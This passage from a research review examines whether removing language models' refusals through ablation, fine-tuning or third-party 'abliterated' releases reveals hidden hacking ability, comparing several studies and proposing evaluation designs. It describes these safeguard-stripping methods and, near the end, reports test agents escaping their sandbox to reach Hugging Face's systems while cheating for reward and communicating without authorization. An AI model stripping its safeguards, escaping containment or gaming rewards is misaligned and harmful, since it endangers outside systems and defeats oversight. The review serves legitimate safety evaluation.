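Here p is the chance of success on one try, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α were 0.5, 100 tries would help only as much as 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% after 367 tries. This is an extrapolation, so the exact number means little, but repetition was clearly an inefficient substitute for skill. Wallace and colleagues note that hundreds of tries may be practical for someone searching source code on their own computers. On a live network, that many tries could give the attacker away.

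### Why the training added so little

The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so a was already 1 in the formula above and the first term was zero. Any gain had to come from more skill or better use of existing skill.

The web browser didn't help much either. The trained model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Most failures Wallace and colleagues saw came from general weaknesses. The model mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches. It had already been trained extensively as a general agent, so training on a few hundred security puzzles was unlikely to fix these problems.

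The training set was also small and uneven. It covered cryptography well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers used simple scaffolds and acknowledge that more elaborate ones might have produced better results. Some error bars spanned several percentage points, so a modest real gain could have gone undetected. The study is therefore good evidence that refusals weren't hiding hacking ability in gpt-oss, but weaker evidence that nobody could have trained it to hack better.

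In biology, refusals did hide ability. The original model scored about 0% on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused them. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the researchers' approximate human-expert baseline of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browser. The trained model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, a task the original model mostly didn't refuse.

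OpenAI's researchers reported results for a version of the model with anti-refusal training alone, the comparison needed to separate hidden ability from new skill. METR, an evaluation group, had urged OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the training and to say which failures came from refusals. METR's review of the study's methods (2025) lists this among the recommendations that OpenAI carried out. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted 9.

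METR was less satisfied with how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High, because the company had not published clear criteria. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't reach High in either field. The comparisons with other open-weight models are harder to judge, since those models weren't maliciously fine-tuned. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with those models.

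### What later models have changed

The toolkit and gpt-oss studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, which were far weaker at hacking than today's. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. That three-month gain was far larger than the gain gpt-oss got from specialized training.

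Newer models can also finish a cyber range. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. This range is not one of the five on which gpt-oss and o3 scored zero, but it is a long attack that a model has to complete on its own. In 2025, OpenAI judged all its models to be below High for cybersecurity. It later rated Sol as High and could not rule out "Critical", the next level up, for a newer model.

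Capability fine-tuning may also work better on a stronger model. Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, like the anti-refusal version, only works if the model sometimes succeeds and can be rewarded. Two successes in ten attempts at a cyber range are enough to train on, but a model that never finishes the range learns nothing from a reward for finishing it. If poor time management and tool use kept gpt-oss from benefiting, newer models that have overcome these problems could gain more from the same challenges.

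Z.ai's GLM-5.3 fits this explanation. The company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and every gain came from post-training. Fewer refusals probably explain little of the improvement, because GLM-5.2 had already attempted every exploit task in CAISI's small sample. But the post-training wasn't limited to hacking, so some of the gain may come from better general skills as an agent.

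Refusals have also changed. o3's refusal rate of 0.7% was low enough for an evaluator to ignore, but refusals kept SaferAI from finishing its benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7. For open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) now calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. The gpt-oss result can't replace such a test on a newer model, because fine-tuning may reveal more hidden ability in the newer model and may also teach it more.

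## The methods compared on code and vulnerability tasks

Most studies so far tested one or two ways of removing refusals, each on its own models and questions, so their numbers are hard to compare. David and Gervais tried prompting, ablation and fine-tuning on the same models with the same 60 prompts. The models only wrote answers, with no tools and no ability to run commands. This makes a refusal easier to tell from a mistake than in an agent's long run, but it leaves out much of what hacking requires.

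The models were small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Of the 60 prompts, 30 were defensive security tasks, such as repairing insecure code, identifying what a patch fixes or classifying a vulnerability from its description. Another 20 were ordinary questions on subjects like arithmetic and logic. The last 10 were misuse requests, which asked in general terms for help with unauthorized activity.

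### Five separate scores

David and Gervais define five quantities, each of them an average over one set of prompts:

- Refusal is the share of security tasks that the model declines.
- Attempt is the share of security tasks that it tries. Any answer counts if it is neither a refusal nor empty.
- Task score is the quality of the answers to the security tasks, from 0 to 1. An answer earns the fraction of required concepts that it mentions.
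- General score is the same measure for the ordinary questions.
- Unsafe compliance is the share of misuse requests to which the model responds with something that reads like instructions.

Combining the refusal rate, task score and general score into one number would hide which of them changed. If refusals fall but the task score stays the same, the model has become more willing, but the test shows no other benefit. If the general score also falls, the procedure has probably damaged the model.

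David and Gervais treat unsafe compliance as a drawback, since they want models that help authorized defenders without helping everyone else. For someone measuring latent capability, a rise in unsafe compliance is mainly a sign that the removal worked, because a model that still refuses most misuse requests may also refuse the more alarming tasks in a hacking test.

The table shows the main results, averaged over the three models. It leaves out the attempt rate, which is 1 minus the refusal rate unless the model returns an empty answer.

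| Version | Refusal | Task score | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Original, told the task is authorized | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Random direction deleted | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions deleted | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Trained on ordinary tasks | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
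| Trained on security tasks | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Trained on both | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

Deleting the refusal direction raised the task score from 0.46 to 0.50, a gain that could easily be chance. Deleting a random direction, which should have no special connection with refusal, reduced refusals of security tasks by the same amount and gave a score of 0.47. In a side experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, deleting random directions at different layers gave scores from 0.43 to 0.68, and deleting refusal directions at those layers gave scores from 0.46 to 0.64.

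Ablation clearly made the models more willing to help with misuse. Unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47 (from 3 to 14 of the 30 answers), while deleting a random direction left it at 0.10. But the models had refused few of the security tasks to begin with. If they had complied with every task and done as well on the refused ones as on the rest, their score would have been only about 0.46 / 0.83 = 0.55.

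It is unclear even whether ablation raises or lowers task scores. In a pilot with 26 of the prompts, it lowered the scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12. In the full test, it raised the largest model's score from 0.39 to 0.54 and the middle model's from 0.53 to 0.59. The reported average implies that the smallest model's score fell by roughly 0.09.

Deleting four directions gave a similar task score and left unsafe compliance at 0.10. That makes the method attractive for a defender's assistant but less reassuring for measuring latent capability, because the models apparently still refused most of the misuse requests.

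### Why the gain from training looks like teaching

Fine-tuning on 240 generated examples of security tasks eliminated the refusals and raised the task score from 0.46 to 0.87. The original models refused 17% of the tasks, so perfect answers to all of those would have raised the score only to 0.63. If the original models would have done as well on the refused tasks as on the others, fewer refusals account for about 0.09 of the 0.41 gain and better answers for the other 0.32.

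This argument relies on David and Gervais's count of refusals, which they made by searching for stock phrases. Young cites an informal comparison in which such a search found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and an AI judge found more than 33. But for compliance alone to explain a score of 0.87, the original models would have had to refuse at least 41% of the tasks and been able to answer all of those perfectly. That seems very unlikely for models this small.

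Training on security tasks alone raised the score on ordinary questions from 0.74 to 0.83. Models have no reason to refuse arithmetic, so this gain also suggests that the training taught them something rather than only removing refusals. They may have learned from the examples to write the kind of answer the scoring rewards. Answers earn credit for mentioning the right concepts, so a model can gain a lot by learning which terms usually appear in answers to such tasks.

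David and Gervais also tested whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model could write working code by having it repair four insecure functions and checking the results with automatic tests. The original model repaired one, the version trained on security tasks repaired two, and neither refused any. Four functions are too few to measure a difference, but the result is much less impressive than the same model's rise from 0.46 to 0.88 on the written tasks.

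The study has no version trained only to comply. The researchers trained one for "refusal suppression", which also scored 0.87, but its training included 240 security examples. The closest substitute is the version trained on 480 ordinary examples, which scored 0.50. Its unsafe compliance tripled to 0.30, so harmless training weakened refusals here, as it did in the Safety Gap Toolkit study. The 0.87 is therefore good evidence that a little training could improve these models on such tasks, but it is weak evidence that the originals already had the ability without showing it.

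### Larger models and real vulnerabilities

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used larger models and flaws from real software. It compared Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B with refusal-ablated versions published by third parties. An answer counted as unusable and scored zero if the model refused or the scoring software couldn't read the output.

Some tasks asked the models to say whether a piece of code was vulnerable, name the type of weakness or point to the vulnerable lines. The researchers measured the last of these partly with line-level F1. If P is the share of the lines named by the model that really are vulnerable, and R is the share of the vulnerable lines that it names, then

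F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that names five lines, including two of the four vulnerable ones, has P = 0.4 and R = 0.5, so its F1 is about 0.44. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Gemma: original | Gemma: stripped | Qwen: original | Qwen: stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a vulnerability | 58.42 | 57.22 | 55.67 | 56.83 |
| Naming the weakness | 19.25 | 18.50 | 13.50 | 15.83 |
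| Ranking a vulnerable line first | 9.00 | 10.10 | 4.10 | 6.95 |
| Line-level F1 | 3.84 | 4.00 | 2.08 | 3.91 |

The stripped Gemma was slightly worse at the first two tasks and slightly better at finding lines. The stripped Qwen did better at all four. Its F1 for finding lines almost doubled, but both versions usually pointed to the wrong ones. Detection was also poor, given that guessing would get half of the yes-or-no answers right.

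Refusals hardly affected these results. Both versions of Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time. The stripped Qwen gave fewer usable answers than the original (92% against 97% for detection), so its higher scores came from better answers. Its F1 was more than double the original's, at 4.48% against 2.18%, when the prompt asked for an ordinary code review, and the gains were smaller when the prompt used security language. This suggests that the original Qwen wasn't quietly holding back on requests that sounded like hacking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of ablation, since the third-party version may differ from the original in some other way.

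Both Gemma versions also gave a different weakness label for roughly 28% to 33% of the code samples when the researchers changed only the wording of the prompt. A difference of about a point between the original and the stripped model therefore means little.

### Patches, and what the wording does to them

Refusals seem to have mattered much more when Gemma had to write a patch. Li and colleagues gave it 59 vulnerabilities in Java programs, each with three wordings of the request, for a total of 177 tasks. They then checked how far each patch got:

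| Stage reached | Original | Stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answer | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Patch applied to the program | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
| Program compiled | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Known attack blocked | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| All tests passed | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

The stripped model produced 3.6 times as many patches that compiled, partly because it gave 2.3 times as many usable answers and partly because its usable answers were more likely to compile (48% against 30%). Compiling is a low bar, though, and only 6 of the 58 patches that compiled passed every test.

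Most of the difference came from how the original model responded to the wording. With neutral code-review language, it gave 32 usable answers to the 59 tasks. It gave 13 when the prompt added that the review was authorized, and 8 when the prompt used professional security terms. It produced no working fix with either of those wordings. Campbell and colleagues found that claims of authorization were associated with more refusals in models much older than Gemma 4, so the problem has evidently not disappeared.

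With neutral wording, the original model actually produced more complete fixes than the stripped one. Li and colleagues repeated this part of the test with vulnerabilities in Python and in C and C++:

| Language | Tasks | Usable: original | Usable: stripped | Fixed: original | Fixed: stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 59 | 32 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Python | 71 | 68 | 61 | 6 | 5 |
| C and C++ | 65 | 62 | 54 | 7 | 4 |

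Over the three languages, the original model made 15 fixes and the stripped model made 10, out of 195 tasks. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that ablation revealed hidden skill at repairing code. In Java, the original model made 2 fixes in 59 tasks when asked in neutral language, the same rate as the stripped model's 6 in 177. Rewording the request seems to have worked as well as editing the weights. An evaluator who can describe a task neutrally should try that first, although a request to build an exploit is hard to phrase as routine code review.

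Both versions were weak at this work. Gemma's 6 of 71 is about 8%. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), the source of the Python tasks, tested a range of models and agents on 230 vulnerabilities, and the best fixed 23.0%. Results from the intermediate stages can also make a model look better than it is. Half of the stripped Gemma's Java patches that blocked the known attack failed the fuller tests, and *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that blocking a sample attack often overstates the quality of a repair.

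### Models that comply and still fail

A model's skill limits what removing its refusals can achieve. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Willing but Unable* by ablating three Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They gave each model safe Python code that queries a database and asked it to rewrite the code to contain SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets a user's input alter the database command. Such examples could help train software that detects vulnerabilities.

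The 70 programs were 20 longer web applications and 50 short snippets. The researchers ran each program three times on the original and ablated versions of each model, for a total of 1,260 answers. Three automatic checkers looked for the flaw, and two of the researchers examined every answer that a checker flagged. The table gives percentages. After ablation, no model refused more than 2% of the requests.

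| Model and programs | Original refused | Original succeeded | Ablated succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, longer programs | 0 | 32 | 25 |
| 3B, short snippets | 7 | 50 | 48 |
| 7B, longer programs | 73 | 22 | 90 |
| 7B, short snippets | 5 | 94 | 89 |
| 14B, longer programs | 100 | 0 | 88 |
| 14B, short snippets | 100 | 0 | 97 |

The 14-billion-parameter model refused everything, so its original score didn't measure its skill. After ablation, it succeeded nearly every time. The smallest model had refused almost nothing, and ablation didn't help it. Sometimes it copied the safe code and only added a comment, and sometimes it changed an unrelated part of the program and left the secure query intact. Its scores fell slightly after ablation, but by no more than they varied between runs.

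The 7-billion-parameter model's results on the longer programs are a rare test of correcting a score by dividing it by the attempt rate. The original model attempted 16 of 60 runs and succeeded in 13 of those, or 81%. After ablation removed the refusals, it succeeded in 90%. The corrected score was fairly close, probably because the tasks were so similar that the refused ones were no harder than the rest. With only 16 attempts, luck could also have produced the nine-point gap.

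These results are weak evidence of how much damage ablation usually does. Carleo and colleagues accepted an edited model only if it rarely refused, its perplexity on harmless prompts stayed close to the original's, and it still wrote sensible code. If a model failed any check, they repeated the edit with different settings. An evaluator could sensibly do the same, but because of this selection, the study shows how models perform after a successful edit, not how often edits succeed. It also covers only one kind of flaw, in one programming language and one family of models.

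Earlier work on exploits had also found willing models that lacked the skill. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) asked five models to attack programs from security exercises. Two small "uncensored" models cooperated 93% and 95% of the time, and GPT-4o 97%. None of the five produced a working exploit for programs whose variables and functions the researchers had renamed to make memorized solutions less useful. These results don't show what newer, far more capable models can do, but they show that a compliance rate can be a misleading measure of danger.

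### What carries over to frontier hacking

The three main studies fit the earlier arithmetic, which showed that a model has little to gain from ablation if it rarely refuses. The Qwen coder that refused everything gained about 90 points or more. The small models in *Ablating Safety* refused a sixth of their tasks and gained almost nothing. Gemma gained a great deal with security wording and nothing with neutral wording.

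The differences between model families are harder to predict. After ablation, Qwen3.6 was better at line-finding and Gemma's performance hardly changed, though neither model had been refusing the task. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect of ablation on one model and use it to correct the results of another, even within the same family, as the three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder show.

The tested models are also much less capable than frontier models. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and software vulnerabilities, agents had by November 2026 found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human intervention. Refusals can hide more skill in a model that capable, so a small gain from removing them in a 3-billion-parameter model, or in a Gemma model that fixes 8% of the flaws it is shown, is weak evidence that the gain would be small in a frontier model.

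These tests may understate how much refusals can lower a hacking score, because their defensive requests probably provoke fewer refusals than requests to build exploits. They may also understate the damage from removing refusals, which can build up over a long agent run.

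## Hacking agents tested with and without their refusals

Agent tasks are a harder test than written answers for a model whose refusals have been removed, because small losses of competence add up from step to step.

### How small damage grows over a long run

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how quickly this happens if every step has the same chance p of success and any mistake ends the run. The success rate after t steps is pᵗ, so it falls to s after H steps, where

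H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets 99.5% of steps right can complete an attack of about 138 steps half the time. At 99%, it can complete one of about 69 steps half the time, so this half-point drop in accuracy per step halves the length of attack it can manage.

Real agents can correct some mistakes, but a mistake can also lead to others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table matching words to numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models almost always got the first step right. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later ones. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem, so a clumsy edit may do the most harm to agents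 that act without much reasoning.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent runs, calls the assumption of independent errors "a useful null model" rather than a confirmed law. The evidence it reviews suggests that long runs tend to go either fine or completely wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. An evaluator therefore can't calculate an agent's loss from a short test and has to measure it on the agent.

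Small errors can also end a run by using up its budget, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out. An agent that needs three tries to format each command may run out of messages before it gets to the hard part of an attack, leaving a transcript with no refusal and no wrong answer.

### Four pairs of models on 30 tasks

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, tested agents rather than written answers. They compared four open-weight models with versions that third parties had published as "uncensored" or "abliterated". The agents worked in isolated environments on small programs with planted flaws. They had six tasks of each of five kinds: finding a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, proving that an input triggers it, confirming that a patch works and writing a report. Each version attempted every task five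 times, for a total of 150 runs. Two extra prompts for the largest model brought the number of security runs to 1,500.

The researchers also ran 800 controls, in which all eight models tried 20 ordinary coding tasks, such as fixing a parsing error, five times per task with the same scaffold. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, with both sets of coding tasks combined.

| Model | Security: original | Security: stripped | Ordinary coding: original | Ordinary coding: stripped |
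|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 | 14.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0 | 10.7 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 0.0 | 1 | 0 |

The Gemma models with their refusals removed did much better than the originals at finding flaws, checking whether attackers could reach them and writing reports. No model in any family could prove a trigger or verify a patch.

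Gemma's gains are unlikely to be due to luck. David and Gervais repeatedly swapped the two versions' results at random, task by task. A gap as large as the real gap appeared only about 2% of the time for the larger Gemma and 3% for the smaller.

### Why removed refusals can't explain Gemma's gain

The original Gemma 31B refused nothing in its 150 runs, and the researchers found no cases in which it held back a necessary step. Its P(attempt) was already 1, so removing refusals could not have raised its score. Prompts meant to reduce refusals did not raise it either. The original succeeded in one run of 150 with the standard prompt, none when the prompt said that the work was authorized, and one with a jailbreak.

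The controls also suggest that refusals don't explain the stripped Gemma 31B's lead over the original. A model has no reason to refuse to fix a parsing error, yet the stripped model led by 39 points on ordinary coding, compared with 13 on security. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but the advantage wasn't specific to security.

It is less clear what the advantage was. Zero successes in 100 runs of simple coding is suspiciously low for a recent model of this size. Li and colleagues used no scaffold of this kind, and in their study the original Gemma 31B completed more repairs than a stripped version when the wording was neutral. So the original isn't generally the worse programmer, and something about the agent setup probably put it at a disadvantage.

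The original model failed partly because of how it formatted its commands. David and Gervais first used a strict scaffold that accepted only correctly formatted actions. On a subset of ten tasks, the original model failed all 50 runs because of tool errors, while the version without refusals had one such failure. They then switched to a scaffold that listed the files in advance and repaired some common mistakes. The tool failures disappeared, and the successes of the version without refusals rose from 5 to 10, but the original model still solved nothing. In one of these later runs, the original model read the right file but wrote a plausible report that named the wrong function.

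David and Gervais set four conditions for attributing a gain to removing refusals. The version without refusals must solve more tasks than the original, and the original must refuse more or leave out more of the security work. The original's losses must also occur at necessary security steps, and there must be no similar gap between the two versions on ordinary coding. Gemma's results meet the first condition but clearly fail the last.

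The other two pairs offer little support for the idea that stripping helps. Qwen's fall from 8 successes to 3 could be chance. Tool failures ended 124 of the stripped Llama's 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original. When Dombrowski and colleagues ablated the same Llama model, its score on cyber knowledge stayed the same and its trivia answers were almost as good as before. Their edit was different, so the comparison can't show whether ablation tends to damage tool use or whether this release was faulty. But an evaluator who relied on a knowledge test and some trivia could easily miss a fault that keeps a model from working as an agent.

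### DeepSeek and GLM on real vulnerabilities

Zabihi and Pelaseyed tested newer models on flaws from real software, comparing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash each with a third-party version labeled "abliterated". They recorded the exact weights they used, hosted all four models themselves and kept the serving setup the same within each pair.

Their CVE-Bench tasks covered 39 vulnerabilities in web applications, each with and without a description, for 78 variants. They left out one other vulnerability because its test environment didn't work properly. They also chose 120 CyberGym tasks, each from a different software project. Agents could use up to 50 messages on a CVE-Bench task and 100 rounds on a CyberGym task.

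Each version tried each task once. The middle columns of the table count the tasks that only one of the two versions solved.

| Comparison | Original solved | Stripped solved | Only original | Only stripped | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench (78) | 17 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym (120) | 17 | 19 | 7 | 9 | 1.0 |
| GLM, CVE-Bench (78) | 23 | 23 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
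| GLM, CyberGym (120) | 22 | 36 | 6 | 20 | 0.037 |

Because both versions tried the same tasks, the researchers could use a paired test, called McNemar's test. It ignores the tasks that both versions solved or both failed, since these don't favor either one. For GLM on CyberGym, that leaves 26 tasks. If the two versions were equally good, each of these would be like a coin flip, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would be

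p = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,6)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.009

where C(26,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 26. For CVE-Bench, Zabihi and Pelaseyed used a variant of the test that keeps the two versions of each vulnerability together, because they aren't independent.

A striking result is more likely to appear by chance in four comparisons than in one, so the researchers multiplied the smallest p-value by four. This gave 0.037, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the 20 tasks that only the stripped GLM solved had been a tie, the figure would have been 0.059. The stripped GLM's lead on CyberGym is therefore a weak sign of a benefit, and the only one among the four comparisons.

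The other three results don't show that stripping has no effect. For DeepSeek on CVE-Bench, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 4. One run per task is also too few to show which differences would recur. If an agent has an even chance of solving a task, two runs of the same model will give different results half the time. McNemar's test allows for these random differences, but it can't identify which of the 20 tasks the stripped GLM would solve reliably.

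Raising DeepSeek's reasoning effort to the maximum improved the original's CVE-Bench score from 17 to 22, while the stripped version stayed at 14. Damage from the edit might explain why extra reasoning didn't help it. But on the 20 CyberGym tasks that the researchers ran at both settings, the original fell from 6 successes to none at maximum effort. They treat these comparisons as exploratory, and the effort setting evidently matters about as much as the choice between the original and stripped versions.

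### The opposite result through outside providers

Zabihi and Pelaseyed also analyzed archived results from models that outside providers had hosted. On the same 120 CyberGym tasks, the original GLM solved 69 and a version with its refusals removed solved 56. Removing refusals appeared to lower the success rate by about 11 percentage points, whereas in the researchers' own runs it had appeared to raise the rate by nearly 12.

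The choice of tasks can't explain the reversal, because the original GLM led by almost the same margin over all 1,507 CyberGym tasks, with 812 successes to 632. But nearly everything else differed, including the scaffold, the number of answers the agent could submit and the grading software. The providers' records don't identify the exact weights, so their stripped GLM may not be the one that Zabihi and Pelaseyed tested.

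These differences in setup mattered more than stripping did. The original GLM solved 22 of the 120 tasks in one setup and 69 in the other. That gap of 39 percentage points is more than three times the apparent effect of stripping in either setup. Comparing an original model in one setup with a stripped model in the other could therefore show a large gain or a large loss that came mostly from the setup.

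The software that runs a model can affect its score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) ran each of five models on different serving software, keeping the weights, hardware and settings the same. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the best and worst scores were less than 6 points apart. The largest gap was 16.6 points, and in one case the choice of software reversed the ranking of two closely matched models. The benchmarks were short questions and coding problems, so the results don't show how large the effect would be for a hacking agent.

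Outside hosting adds uncertainty because the customer can't see most of these choices. Providers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that two hosted copies of a model with the same compression label can differ sharply in accuracy.

The archived DeepSeek results show why judging by totals alone could mislead. The original model solved 717 of the 1,507 tasks and the version with its refusals removed solved 716, but their outcomes differed on 429 tasks. Some of these differences must be luck, but others could be real gains and losses that cancelled out.

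### Looking for refusals in the runs

If refusals had lowered the original models' scores, telling them that the test was authorized might have helped. Zabihi and Pelaseyed tried this on CVE-Bench by adding a statement that the agent was working offline, in an isolated environment, on practice targets that the evaluator owned. The original DeepSeek's successes rose from 17 to 24. It solved 12 tasks that it had failed without the statement and failed 5 that it had solved, a difference that could still be chance. The statement also included facts about the agent's surroundings that might have helped for reasons unrelated to refusals. The researchers didn't test the stripped DeepSeek with the statement, so they couldn't check whether it would have improved too.

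GLM was the more informative case because both versions received the statement. Each fell from 23 successes to 21. If the original had been refusing tasks that the stripped version accepted, the statement should have helped the original more. Refusals therefore probably weren't lowering GLM's score much on CVE-Bench. The researchers didn't try the statement on CyberGym, where the stripped GLM outscored the original.

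Zabihi and Pelaseyed also searched for refusals in 650 runs by the original models, including 504 failed runs. An AI model reviewed excerpts from every run twice and labeled none of them a refusal. However, in 570 of the runs the excerpts contained no visible text that the phrase search had flagged as a possible refusal, and in 296 they contained none of the agent's prose. The reviewing model could therefore have missed refusals with unusual wording. The sample also included no known refusals to test whether it could recognize one.

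The researchers examined 41 cases, from all their paired comparisons, where the original failed a task that the stripped version solved. In 18 of these, the original hit its limit on rounds or messages. In another 22, the record shows no clear finish, and in one the agent declared itself finished after 37 calls to the model. These endings are consistent with agents that tried and ran out of time, but they don't rule out a refusal partway through.

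Other evidence suggests that refusals can be rare in work like this. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 attacks by models from four providers on one practice target. The prompt described an authorized penetration test, and no model refused. Some Claude runs had entries marked as refused, but these came from server errors. The study used only one target and one description of the job, so it can't establish how often agents refuse in general.

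### What else third parties may have changed

Both agent studies used models whose refusals had been removed by other people, who may have changed more than the refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 such releases between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Some publishers used ablation, some used fine-tuning, and some merged the weights of several models. For 21% of the releases, the published information didn't indicate the method. These counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the releases and nobody checked its accuracy.

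Merging, like fine-tuning, might add skills the original model lacked, while compression might make a model less reliable. A version with its refusals removed can therefore do better or worse than the original for reasons unrelated to refusals.

Models with the label may also still refuse requests. Zabihi and Pelaseyed didn't measure whether their stripped models refused less than the originals on the same requests. If a stripped model still refuses, or the original never refused the test's tasks, equal scores are little evidence of how much ability refusals can hide.

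The files that come with a model's weights can also differ. One is the chat template, which arranges instructions, messages and command results into the text the model reads. The stripped GLM came with an older template than the original model did. Zabihi and Pelaseyed tried both templates on four kinds of conversation and got identical text, so the template probably didn't cause the difference in scores. But they didn't reconstruct the text the models read during the actual runs.

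Third-party releases are still worth testing to learn what someone could do with them today, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much ability the original model's refusals hide.

### A design that would isolate the effect

To isolate the effect of refusals, an evaluator should make the stripped version from the exact copy of the model it will be compared with, and run both with the same template, numerical precision, serving software, scaffold and budget. The evaluator should also test a third version with a random direction deleted, as a control. David and Gervais used this control in *Ablating Safety* but not in their agent study.

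Before the hacking test, the evaluator needs to confirm that the refusals are gone and the model still works, as Carleo and colleagues did. For an agent, this check has to include tool use, because that is where the Llama model with its refusals removed showed faults.

The hacking test should include tasks that the original model refuses as well as tasks that it attempts. Suppose the original refuses 30 of 120 tasks and solves 36 of the other 90. After an edit to remove its refusals, the model solves 10 of the 30 refused tasks and 33 of the other 90. Its total rises from 36 to 43, but it solves 3 fewer of the tasks that the original attempted, which may be damage from the edit. If the edit did proportionally as much damage on the refused tasks, the undamaged model could have solved about 11 of them, which would bring its score without refusals to about 47.

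Refusals and successes both vary between runs, so each version has to try every task several times. Zabihi and Pelaseyed also recommend running the tasks in random order and controlling how the servers start up and reuse stored results. Comparing two separate groups of runs of the original model would help too. If their scores differ by five points, a five-point gap between the original and the version without refusals is weak evidence that removing the refusals had an effect.

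Testing both versions with and without a statement that the hacking is authorized would be a further check. If the statement helps only the original model, refusals are a likely reason for the gap. If it helps both equally, it has probably improved the instructions in some other way. The test should also include ordinary coding tasks, because if the model without refusals gains 39 points on those too, removing refusals has improved something other than its willingness to hack.

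Finally, reviewers have to read complete transcripts, including messages from the middle of a run. The evaluator can mix in transcripts with known refusals to find out how many the reviewers miss.

### Containing the agents

Agents with reduced refusals also need containment strong enough to withstand the hacking abilities being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal hacking test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with refusals reduced and the usual filters off. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had escaped their isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the test's solutions. The incident doesn't show that reduced refusals caused the escape. That would require testing the same models under the same conditions with their normal refusals. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI,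 2026) instead points to cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication between agents and a tendency to adopt one another's goals. It acknowledges that OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning didn't cover these tests, and estimates that the current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that earlier test results had already suggested that such models could carry out an attack like this with their safeguards disabled. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol, and it is building more isolated test environments.

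## How well the tests match an open-weight user or a weight thief

A hacking test measures what a model can do with one evaluator's scaffold, budget and patience. Attackers differ from evaluators and from each other, so a score that fits one attacker may be far off for another. The table lists five kinds of attacker and the test closest to each one's situation.

| Attacker | Safeguards that remain | What the attacker can change | Skill and computing needed | Nearest test |
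|---|---|---|---|---|
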